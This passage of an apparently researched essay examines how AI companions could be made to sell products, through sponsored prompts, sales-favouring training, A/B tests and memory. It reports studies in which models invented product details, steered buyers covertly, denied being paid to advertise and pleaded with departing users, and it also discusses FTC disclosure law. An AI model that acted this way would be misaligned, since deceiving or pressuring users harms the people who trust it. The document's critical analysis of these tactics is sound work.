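The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive without selling noticeably better, which fits poorly with the idea of a bargain between honesty and sales. Misrepresentation rose in all four cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description.

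The best reason to take the experiment seriously is that nobody in it asked for false claims. Training favoured the pitches that customers preferred, and some of those contained invented details. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches too, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, though they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy.

The simulation also leaves out most of what would matter with a companion. Its customers have no history with the seller, and they never receive the product, so a false claim can't lead to a return or a bad review. An operator that needs Daniel's subscription next year risks losing it by misleading him, but it can also take advantage of the trust he has built up over eight months. The experiment can't measure which would matter more.

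Researchers were worried about this kind of training before these studies appeared. Williams and colleagues were studying the effects of training models on user feedback in 2024, and *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites them for the point that such training gives models an incentive to win good ratings. Meta and Slingshot have since used training on user behaviour in products with real users.

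When a companion is trained towards a commercial goal, the evidence is in the scoring rules, the data and the developer's records. An investigator who had only the finished model would find no written instruction to sell, and the system prompt might not contain one either. Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own maker than to its rivals. The effect showed up only in statistics over many answers, and the researchers leave open whether anyone at the companies intended it. The study concerns reputation, not sales, but a companion that slightly favoured its operator's products could be just as hard to detect in one conversation.

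### Experiments that keep whichever version earns more

Companies routinely give two groups of users different versions of a product and keep the one that does better. This practice, called A/B testing, requires only the versions and a number to compare them by.

Suppose Clara's operator tests two models on users who are about to cancel. With the first, Clara wishes them well, and 8% of 10,000 users stay for another year. With the second, she tends to plead with them to stay, and 11% of another 10,000 do. At $120 a year, the second model brings in $36,000 more, so the operator adopts it for everyone. The manager who approved the change may have seen only the two percentages. Nobody wrote the pleading. A language model can plead without being told to, because people plead in much of the text it learned from.

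Nie and colleagues report that Meta ran week-long tests of eight new versions of its character model after launch, and seven did better than the version they were tested against. The largest gains were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much they used them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that engagement is directly tied to revenue in companion apps, so an operator can use such a test to try to increase revenue even if the test only measures engagement.

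Outside AI companions, companies already use measures closer to a sale. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service where AI avatars present products. Nearly two million visitors took part, and the new system led to more product page views per visitor. Those avatars are openly shop hosts, but an operator could run the same test on a companion.

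An experiment's records show what the company measured, what it found and when it switched. If someone had read the conversations and noticed the pleading before the switch, the company could no longer call it an accident, though how much that matters in law is a separate question.

### Memory and the choice of moment

Memory makes the other routes more precise, because a model that receives stored details about a user along with a sales instruction can fit the pitch to that person. Clara might mention the supplement after Daniel's third bad night in a row and say that his late wife would have wanted him to rest.

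The flight experiments come close to testing this. Wu and colleagues included a line about each customer, such as "You know that the customer is a neurosurgeon at a major teaching hospital." A companion's memory store could supply the same kind of line. Without being told to consider wealth, the models recommended the more expensive flight to well-off customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer customers 48.6% of the time. Maier and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in all ten open-weight models.

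Researchers varied the customer's wealth and the booking site's commission separately in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

This tendency can protect people, since a model may not recommend an expensive flight if the conversation shows that the user is poor. It could also work against Daniel, because the model would be more likely to recommend the $25,000 annuity once he has told Clara about his savings.

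Kontext says that advertisers can reach users "precisely at each stage of their journey", but it describes analysing the current session and doesn't mention long-term memory. Using memory this way would leave a record if the operator logs which stored facts it sends with each message. Memory and sponsorship can be combined without anyone planning it, because one team may build the memory to make Clara a better listener while another adds a sponsor, and the model receives both in the same block of text.

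### What is known about deployed companions

Each of these routes is technically possible, and companies use several of them in other products. But none of the studies described here shows that an operator trained or instructed a companion on the market to sell other companies' goods. The characters that Rauh and colleagues recorded helped sell the apps' own subscriptions and items.

The closest lead comes from SmartyAds, which sells Kontext's advertising space to its own clients. It invites readers to see an advertisement "inside a live AI conversation" on Chai, a companion app. This suggests that other companies' advertising has reached conversations with companions, but it doesn't show that a character recommended the product as its own idea or that anyone had told it to.

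A companion's words alone can't show whether a commercial goal shaped them, because different causes can produce the same words. One of the companions that Chen and Hiniker describe threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The cause could have been an instruction to keep users, training on engagement, or an experiment that rewarded clinging. The model may also have been imitating melodramatic fiction, with no commercial cause. Operators hold the prompts, scoring rules, test results and commission contracts that could distinguish these explanations.

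## What persuasion and attachment do to buying decisions

A sponsor's line in a system prompt makes money only if users act on the recommendation. Shopping experiments have measured how often they do, but experiments on companions have mostly measured how long an emotional appeal can keep a person talking.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

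| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, instructed to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
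| Chat, instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference when the assistant described every book neutrally. Instructing it to persuade made a very large difference, and this worked about equally well with all five models.

The assistant wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and it added caveats to its descriptions of the rivals. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it fits the flight-booking experiments, in which models steered customers by what they praised and what they left out. The assistant rarely made things up, so checking its statements about the sponsored book would usually have revealed no errors.

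Participants in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them. They chose sponsored products at a rate 5.7 points lower than the unlabelled group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the margins of error allow for anything from no effect to a cut of about 12 points, and the two groups took part about two weeks apart. But even a 12-point cut would leave sponsored books far above their 20% share, so labels may protect buyers rather poorly even if they are legally necessary.

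Hiding the sales pitch roughly halved the sponsor's advantage over chance, because the assistant had to give up some of its more effective tactics.

### What the buyers noticed, and whether they lost anything

The detection score is easy to misread because it combines whether participants noticed any bias with how accurately they identified the sponsored books. Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the system favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. In the group that met undisguised persuasion, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The labelled group's 35.1% probably understates how many saw the labels, because a person can see that a book is sponsored without concluding that the assistant is biased.

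Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that the assistant had convinced participants, since people who had merely given in should have been quick to take the money.

A less impressive explanation is that the assistant was moving people from one decent book to another, since the software picked the sponsored books at random and they were on average as good as the others. The participants also cared rather little about the books, which cost $7.40 on average. About two thirds of people gave theirs up for a dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. So the cash test shows that steering need not leave buyers worse off when the products are equally good. It did not cover sponsored products that are worse or more expensive, where a hidden commission would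 do the most damage.

Participants could change their minds after a debriefing in which they learned which books the system had promoted. In each group that had met a persuasive assistant, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The book was the same as before, so these people seem to have objected to how they had come to choose it. This is some evidence that the way they were influenced harmed them, even where the outcome was fine. But the debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have encouraged people to reject the book. That would also help explain why people in the labelled group changed their minds just as often, though they had known about the sponsors all along.

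Participants in this experiment did not spend their own money and had not used the assistant before. The median session took about 11 minutes. The researchers leave open whether repeated use would build trust or suspicion.

### Advertisements that use what the chatbot knows

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a version closer to what an operator with a memory store could do. Its chatbot inferred each user's age, interests and personality from the conversation and worked a suitable product into its replies. The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, and used it for tasks such as planning a trip. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements in replies with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

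Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the replies and assumed that the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those who received the "Sponsored" link did not notice it. Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none, possibly because some of them mistook the advertisers' links for references. The ratings fell when the advertisements were labelled. One person asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

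These groups had only about 30 people each, the chatbot advertised far more often than a commercial product probably would, and the experiment did not measure purchases. Only seven participants clicked on any link. The experiment shows that people can mistake an advertisement for advice, which is a necessary step towards a sale, but it does not show that they go on to buy anything.

People's opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to how much it influences them, so the two experiments on labels don't necessarily conflict, even though trust fell in one and choices barely moved in the other. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked the shares of three drug companies, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then ranked them again. Matching the AI's manner to the user's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. When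 the AI fitted its arguments to the user's circumstances and values, using the same evidence, the proportion who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, but none of seven ratings of the AI, including trust and likeability, changed detectably.

Personal details don't always make an assistant more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an assistant argue against experts' advice on a flood-protection budget, and it was less persuasive when it built its explanations around the user's job or hobbies. Whether personal details help probably depends on how relevant they are to the decision. A comparison with someone's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, whereas a person's goals do bear on which shares to prefer. Daniel's bad nights are similarly relevant to buying a sleep supplement, and his savings to buying an annuity.

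In both experiments the AI learned about people from a questionnaire. A companion learns over months of conversation, and users tell it things they might not put on a form. *Ads That Talk Back*, a set of slides by Tang, Sun and colleagues about their advertising experiment, compares such chatbots to paid influencers. It lists parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with celebrities or characters, among the things advertisers could exploit, though the researchers did not test this.

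### Companions that resist a goodbye

The Rauh audit recorded only single replies to a user who was leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, tallies replies to 1,200 goodbyes sent to six real apps, 200 to each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell and judged the reply.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative. The rate ranged from 59% at PolyBuzz to 13.5% at Chai, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and runs as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The average across all six was 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others claimed that the companion would suffer, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user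 would miss, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the goodbye.

Every conversation was new and very short, so these replies were the apps' ordinary behaviour rather than the product of a long relationship. The conversations also don't show how often a regular user would get such replies. In three sets of chat logs, people said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

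The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average. Those told that Jessie existed solely for them and needed them stayed 42 seconds. The most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", kept people for 98 seconds and raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.6.

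The paper's headline figure, engagement up to 14 times higher, is so large mainly because people who got the polite reply wrote almost nothing. The largest effect on time spent was less than a minute and a half, and people did not enjoy the extra conversation more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. After the other appeals, anger led people to write more, often to object, so an operator that counted only messages would record angry users as engaged. Among those who replied, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were careful to be polite about it.

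In a separate test of the risk to companies, the researchers showed 1,137 people one exchange with an imaginary app. On a 100-point scale, the intention to stop using the app was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the claim to need the user, and 74 after the message about grabbing the user's arm. The latter two replies also made people more inclined to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message did the company no detectable harm on any measure. If actual users react in the same way, bad publicity will discourage companies from using clingy messages but not from using "one more thing", the most effective tactic.

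This research comes closest to Daniel's purchase of the annual plan, because Clara pleaded just as he was about to cancel. But the people who talked to Jessie had nothing to cancel and were free to go at any time. That they talked for an extra 26 seconds doesn't show that they would have spent $120.

### When the user is attached

The participants in the Chen and Hiniker interviews did have relationships to lose. Thirteen of the 16 also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. Another participant wanted to leave Kindroid but went back because his companions' moving faces seemed lifelike.

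One woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they quarrelled, and she had to win him back. The quarrels quickly used up the app's free daily messages. "Then you have to pay for more," she said. Her account doesn't establish that anyone designed the quarrels to make her pay, but the app earned money from her wish to repair the relationship. She had no product to evaluate and didn't need to be convinced that more messages were worth the price.

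Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns because they use people's impulse to build and look after relationships to benefit the product. Their interviews can't show how common these designs are, because they recruited participants online, including some who had posted publicly about their companions, and the participants chose which chats to share. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-written version of a mentally ill character from a novel, which makes it more plausible that the model was imitating fiction.

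*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) offers a theory of why users find it hard to leave an AI companion. Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people stay close to someone, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. De Freitas finds all four among companion users, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

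The more original part of the theory is that people have a separate impulse to protect someone who seems distressed, and a companion can trigger it by appearing to suffer. A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer others to care for. Daniel, a widower, fits this description.

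De Freitas predicts from this that stronger attachment will make a companion's displays of distress better at keeping users in conversation. He hasn't tested the prediction, and it concerns engagement, not buying. The Jessie experiment gives it only mixed support. Jessie's claim to need the user was among the weaker appeals, and guilt didn't explain why people stayed. These results could count against the theory, but the theory would also lead us to expect them from people who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

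An AI's design affects how attached people become to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for example by expressing feelings or showing interest in the user. The relationship-seeking versions added 6 points to sadness at parting and 10 points to the sense of being understood, on a 100-point scale. People found these versions more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over the month, while sadness at parting kept growing.

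Reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, is the most relevant measure for sales. Relationship-seeking raised it by only 2.7 points, while talking about emotional and personal subjects instead of politics raised it by 8.6. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, which is somewhat surprising given how much companion users value memory, though the relationship-seeking models seemed to remember people even when they had no memory of earlier chats.

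### Would an attached user be easier to sell to?

None of these experiments varied people's attachment to a companion and then recorded what they bought. No such study has turned up in AI research, although there may be one in marketing journals. *Talk2AI* (2026) covers repeated contact, with four rounds of persuasive conversations between an AI and 770 Italian adults, but it concerns beliefs rather than purchases. Even together, the findings that an assistant can sell books to strangers and that a companion can delay a goodbye do not show that affection makes people more likely to buy.

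There are good reasons to suspect that attachment to a companion increases its influence over users. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared only persuaders who were strangers to their audience, but it notes that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she trusted her companion more, and asked for its judgement more often, after it defended her habit of giving up. And if De Freitas is right about caregiving, some users would buy things to avoid disappointing a companion, whatever they thought of the product.

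Other evidence suggests no effect. De Freitas and colleagues repeated the "one more thing" test with 1,160 people who had talked to Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes, and the length of the conversation made no difference. Ten extra minutes is too little time to build a relationship, so the result is better evidence about curiosity than about attachment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a much longer test, in which an assistant secretly argued one side of the debate over universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Users' views hardly changed, but only 44% of users had even one conversation in which the assistant argued its side. Opinions about public policy may also be harder to change than a choice between two sleep remedies.

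A warmer chatbot may also be less convincing. In the flood-budget experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that greetings, praise and emojis weakened the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, though they didn't detectably change anyone's decision. People who trusted the assistant's competence moved further towards its position, while those who trusted it emotionally moved less. *CompanionSim* (2026) reports that people trusted companion chatbots less when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user. The effect of companion-like behaviour was clear among women and absent among men. However, these participants had only just started using the chatbots, and a declaration of friendship that is off-putting at first may be welcome after eight months.

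Suspicion of the seller's motives could lower sales too. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites research in which people would pay less for products an AI recommended when there were open signs of a profit motive. An attached user who discovered a commission might feel betrayed and stop listening altogether, but most people in the bookshop experiment never suspected anything.

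The effect of attachment may depend on what is for sale. Affection is a direct reason to buy something that keeps the relationship going, such as a renewal, a gift or more messages after a quarrel. A supplement is different because Daniel also has to believe that Clara knows something about sleep. In the Kirk experiment, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking AI without finding it any more helpful. If that pattern holds for companions, attachment should increase sales of the operator's own subscriptions more than sales of a partner's products, though a user who badly wants to please a companion might not distinguish between the two.

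Attachment could also raise sales without making anyone more persuadable. Suppose Clara recommends the supplement once a week, and each recommendation has a 2% chance of success, the same as a stranger's would. A user who leaves after four weeks has about an 8% chance of having bought it, compared with about 50% for one who stays for eight months. The real figure would probably be lower, since someone who has said no ten times is likely to keep saying no. But attached users stay for more attempts, and they have usually told the companion more about themselves. In the share-ranking experiment, that kind of information made the arguments work. A companion selling the annuity would need to succeed only once.

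## The duty to disclose paid recommendations

American law lets an operator sell other companies' products through a companion, but an operator that hides from the user that it is being paid often breaks the ban on deception in section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, developed its guidance on paid recommendations with celebrities, bloggers and influencers in mind, so applying it to a companion requires some argument.

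### When leaving something out is deceptive

Under a test dating from 1983, the FTC treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.

A companion can mislead users with a false representation, such as a claim that a supplement cures insomnia. It can also mislead them by omission if it recommends the supplement without mentioning a commission, even if everything it says about the product is true. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the FTC doesn't have to show that the omission misled anyone.

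When a company directs a practice mainly at one group, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. An operator that advertised mainly to recently bereaved people couldn't defend a hidden commission by arguing that a more detached user would have guessed it existed. But if Clara's operator markets her to everyone, Daniel's grief may count for less.

Information is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The FTC often presumes materiality. According to Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, it does so for express claims, claims the company intended to make, and claims about health, safety or how well a product works. For other implied claims, the FTC has promised to take "special caution" before it finds them material. Sayyed, a former FTC official, also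 notes that a company's motive is irrelevant, so an operator that misleads people with good intentions is still liable.

### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC applies this test to recommendations in its Endorsement Guides (16 CFR Part 255). An endorsement is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser is the party whose opinion the message appears to express, and under the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), that party need only "appear to be" an individual, group or institution. Two public commenters welcomed this change as a way to deal with fabricated endorsers. Another asked the FTC to say expressly that it covers virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that promote products on social media. A companion's persona is also a fabricated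 character, and it talks to each customer privately.

A material connection must be disclosed if even a significant minority of the audience would not reasonably expect it. Most people assume that a film star in a perfume commercial is paid, but they don't assume this of a friend who mentions a perfume over dinner.

The disclosure must be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online it should also be unavoidable, so a user shouldn't have to open a menu or follow a link to find it. If the companion recommends something aloud, it should disclose the payment aloud too. Nothing else in the message may contradict the disclosure.

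The Guides are the FTC's interpretation of section 5 and are not binding rules, so an operator doesn't break the law merely by departing from them. If the FTC sued, it would have to prove deception under the statute, although a company that had ignored the Guides would find it hard to claim that it didn't know what was expected.

### Advertising that looks like something else

An advertisement can also deceive people about whether it is an advertisement. The FTC (2016) has a separate enforcement policy on this, written mainly for "native" advertising, such as a paid article that resembles the news stories around it. The format can be deceptive even if every claim about the product is true, because readers give more weight to a journalist's judgement than to an advertiser's. In 2013, FTC staff had likewise told search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones.

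This policy suits the bookshop experiment, where the assistant's facts were mostly right and what misled people was the appearance of disinterested advice.

### Clara's supplement

Under the Guides, Clara's suggestion is an endorsement if it appears to reflect the opinion of someone other than the advertiser, which here is the company that makes the supplement. Daniel could take the suggestion as Clara's own or as the operator's advice delivered through her, and both the character and the operator are separate from that company. The operator could argue that Clara can't endorse anything because she has never taken a pill or slept badly and Daniel knows she is software, but the test is whose opinion the message appears to reflect. The commission is a material connection that Daniel has little reason to expect, particularly as he already pays for the service.

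The operator has a better argument if Daniel can plainly see that the supplement's maker is advertising to him, for example in a labelled box between two of Clara's replies. The message might then not be an endorsement, but Daniel would already have learned what he needed to know from the label.

Disclosing the commission would not fix every problem with the recommendation. If Clara said that the supplement had helped her sleep, she would be inventing an experience, as the companion in Chen and Hiniker's interviews did when it claimed to have eaten at a restaurant. Posing as an expert would also be a problem. In one of the Guides' examples, a doctor endorses a product after reading only customers' letters or a study of rodents, and the FTC (2025) would hold both the doctor and the advertiser liable. A companion that posed as a sleep specialist would have even less basis for its opinion, and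 the supplement's maker might be liable along with the operator.

The placing and wording of a disclosure matter as much as its existence. Here is how the Guides would probably apply to several that the operator might try:

| What the operator does | Is it likely to be enough? |
|---|---|
| Mentions "commercial partners" in the terms of service | No, because Daniel can easily miss it |
| Tells users at sign-up that the companion may recommend paid products | Probably not for a suggestion made eight months later |
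| Puts a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply | Doubtful; about half the participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues missed one |
| Has Clara say, before naming the product, "The company that runs me earns money if you buy this" | Probably |
| Has Clara say the same and add "but this isn't an advert" | No, because the second part contradicts the first |

The Guides do not require the operator to disclose how much it earns. At the invented commission rates used earlier, it would earn $12 a month from a supplement and $1,250 at once from an annuity, yet Daniel could hear the same disclosure for both. He would know that the operator had an interest in each sale, but not that the annuity earned it about a hundred times as much as a month of the supplement.

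The Guides don't specify how often a companion must repeat a disclosure, but one relevant example involves a house painter who endorses a paint on social media before the manufacturer changes the formula. The FTC would let the dated post stay up, but if the painter reposts it, readers will assume that the painter still holds that view. By the same reasoning, Clara's old message can remain in the chat history, while a new recommendation next week would need its own disclosure. Repeating the disclosure is a heavier burden for a companion than for an influencer, because Clara can return to the subject every night. "Did you order it yet?" is still a sales pitch, but "Did you sleep any better?" is harder to classify once Daniel has a monthly order, since an honest answer might lead him to cancel it and a warm response from Clara might lead him to keep it.

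### Clara's annual plan

Clara's plea for Daniel to stay may not be an endorsement, because the operator both sells the plan and runs Clara, so no outside party is vouching for it. One could reply that Clara appears to be a separate individual with her own reasons for wanting him to stay. Even then, Daniel surely expects the connection between Clara and the company, because he knows whose app he is using and who will charge his card. Disclosing that the company benefits from his renewal would tell him nothing new.

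Deception law would still apply to false statements in the plea. If Clara told Daniel that her memories of him would vanish at midnight unless he renewed, and that was untrue, the operator would have made a checkable false claim about its own product. "I'd miss you" is harder to assess because it is unclear what a reasonable user would take it to mean coming from software. The more serious complaint about this sale is pressure, which falls under the separate ban on unfair practices.

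### The proposed statement of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that could reach some commercial steering, though the agency presented it as a response to AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025. Much of it is about state laws, especially Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which in the FTC's view could push companies to alter accurate outputs. The FTC's only two commissioners, both Republicans, voted for the statement.

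The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on July 7, and public comments closed on July 31. It was still officially listed as proposed at the end of August, with no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would not create new legal duties, as the advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explain. It would tell companies how the FTC intends to use the deception test.

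The reasoning starts from AI companies' marketing, which has told the public, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can. Users therefore expect a system to pursue the objective they gave it. A company is likely to deceive them if it steers outputs "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure, a phrase quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do not count.

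A hidden commission fits this reasoning rather well, arguably better than ideology does. Daniel wants to sleep, and the operator has designed Clara to favour a product that pays it a commission. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) quote a sentence from the draft that makes motive irrelevant: "Whether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". On its blog Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington also reads the theory as covering "ideological or other objectives". An investigator can establish from a contract whether a commission exists, but deciding that an answer about history is ideologically distorted requires a contestable judgement.

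The draft's reasoning does not fit companions perfectly, however, because it relies on advertising for general assistants. Companies promote those as tools for solving problems, but promote companions as friends. A user might expect a friend to be sincere without expecting the best available answer about magnesium tablets, so the FTC would need to show what the operator's own marketing had led people to believe.

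The theory also depends on the operator having steered Clara away from Daniel's objective. If she would have recommended the same supplement without a commission, the operator hasn't done so, and the proposed statement may not apply. The Endorsement Guides still would, because they cover connections that could affect how people weigh the advice, even if they didn't change the advice. The Guides are therefore the stronger tool for sponsored recommendations.

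The proposal could do more where no outside seller pays. An operator might train a companion on whatever keeps users subscribed, and the model might learn to plead with them to stay. A user expects the company to want him to renew, but he may not expect it to have shaped the companion's affection for that purpose. On the FTC's reasoning, the operator might have to disclose this. Sayyed points out, however, that the draft itself accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. A companion designed to be pleasant company will also tend to keep its users. The draft gives no clear way to decide when an objective that users partly expect must be disclosed.

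Frankfurt Kurnit describe the target as a deliberate design decision, but a companion can also learn to mislead through training. In the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment, models learned to misdescribe products despite instructions to stay truthful. An operator whose companion had learned to do this might call it a limitation of the technology. That excuse is weaker under the older test, which is based on the likely effect on consumers. It would also be less believable once the operator had seen its own sales figures.

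Under the proposal, a one-time disclosure may fail if later marketing obscures it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit adds that the further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. A sales commission is far from what Daniel expects of Clara, so on this approach an occasional reminder would not be enough.

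It is uncertain whether the FTC would bring such a case. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the statement withdrawn in full but urges the agency to pursue AI companies that mislead consumers. It also objects to the FTC's decision in December 2025 to set aside an order it had won in an AI endorsement case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews.

### Free-speech objections

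Groups that seldom agree have opposed the proposed statement on First Amendment grounds. Szóka and colleagues, at the think tank TechFreedom, argue that a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech and are mostly not commercial, and that the government can't check whether such speech is accurate or balanced without deciding what those words mean. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether "Fair and Balanced" was a deceptive slogan for Fox News, because the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that it was not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

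This is a strong objection to a federal standard of ideological neutrality, but a much weaker one to a duty to disclose commissions, and Szóka and colleagues concede most of the point. They write that when a user asks for advice on products and the answer reflects a hidden financial interest, "such surreptitious advertising may, of course, be deceptive". The user in their example asks for advice, whereas Clara raises the supplement unprompted. That makes her remark look more like an advertisement, though an operator could say that it is one remark in a long and mostly personal conversation.

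The operator might use that to claim full protection for the whole exchange. The Supreme Court considered a similar mixture in *Bolger* (1983), where a condom maker had mailed pamphlets that combined health information with promotion. The Court treated the pamphlets as commercial speech even though they discussed public health. It gave weight to the combination of three features: they were advertisements, they referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive. Clara's supplement pitch has at least the last two, and the commission makes it easier to call the pitch an advertisement.

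*FTC v. Agora Financial* may help distinguish a companion's unpaid advice from a paid recommendation. The publisher sold a book about diabetes but no treatment, and a federal court declined to judge most of the book's medical claims. But the court found two misleading statements in the advertising, including the promise that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, when part of the book was about diet. Clara's unpaid thoughts on sleep resemble the contents of the book. Once the operator earns a commission on a particular bottle, it has a commercial interest in the product Clara recommends, which the publisher in *Agora* did not have in any treatment.

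Forced disclosure raises a constitutional problem because the First Amendment also limits what the government can make people say. Courts allow the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a commercial service. Critics say a company could not comply with the proposed statement without describing its own values as a departure from accuracy. "We earn money if you buy this" avoids that problem because it is a factual claim that a company can make without taking a side in a political dispute. Sayyed recommends limiting the required disclosures to facts for this reason.

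Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) go further and suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish their system prompts. They cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publication would expose an instruction for Clara to promote a partner's supplement, but only to people who looked for it, and Daniel is unlikely to do so. It would not reveal a preference she had acquired in training.

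Critics also doubt the FTC's evidence about what users expect. The draft relies on a finding that only 8.7% of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. As Szóka and colleagues observe, people may not check because they are busy or lazy. When a company omits information, the FTC can sometimes presume what consumers believed, but at other times it needs evidence. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska for lack of evidence that shoppers thought Alaska Natives had made them. A case about a hidden commission might need such evidence too. The shopping experiments offer some, since most people who used the undisguised sales assistant noticed no bias.

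Szóka and colleagues would leave the rest to competition, because users can ask several services the same question and compare the answers. That works for someone choosing a flight. But users must first suspect something is wrong, and comparison works badly for an unrequested suggestion from a companion with no equivalent elsewhere.

It is still somewhat uncertain how courts will treat AI-generated speech. *Moody* did not settle the question, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open problem in a separate opinion. But false or misleading advertising had little constitutional protection before chatbots existed, and it would be odd if a company gained more protection by having software deliver it.

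### Keeping the selling out of the conversation

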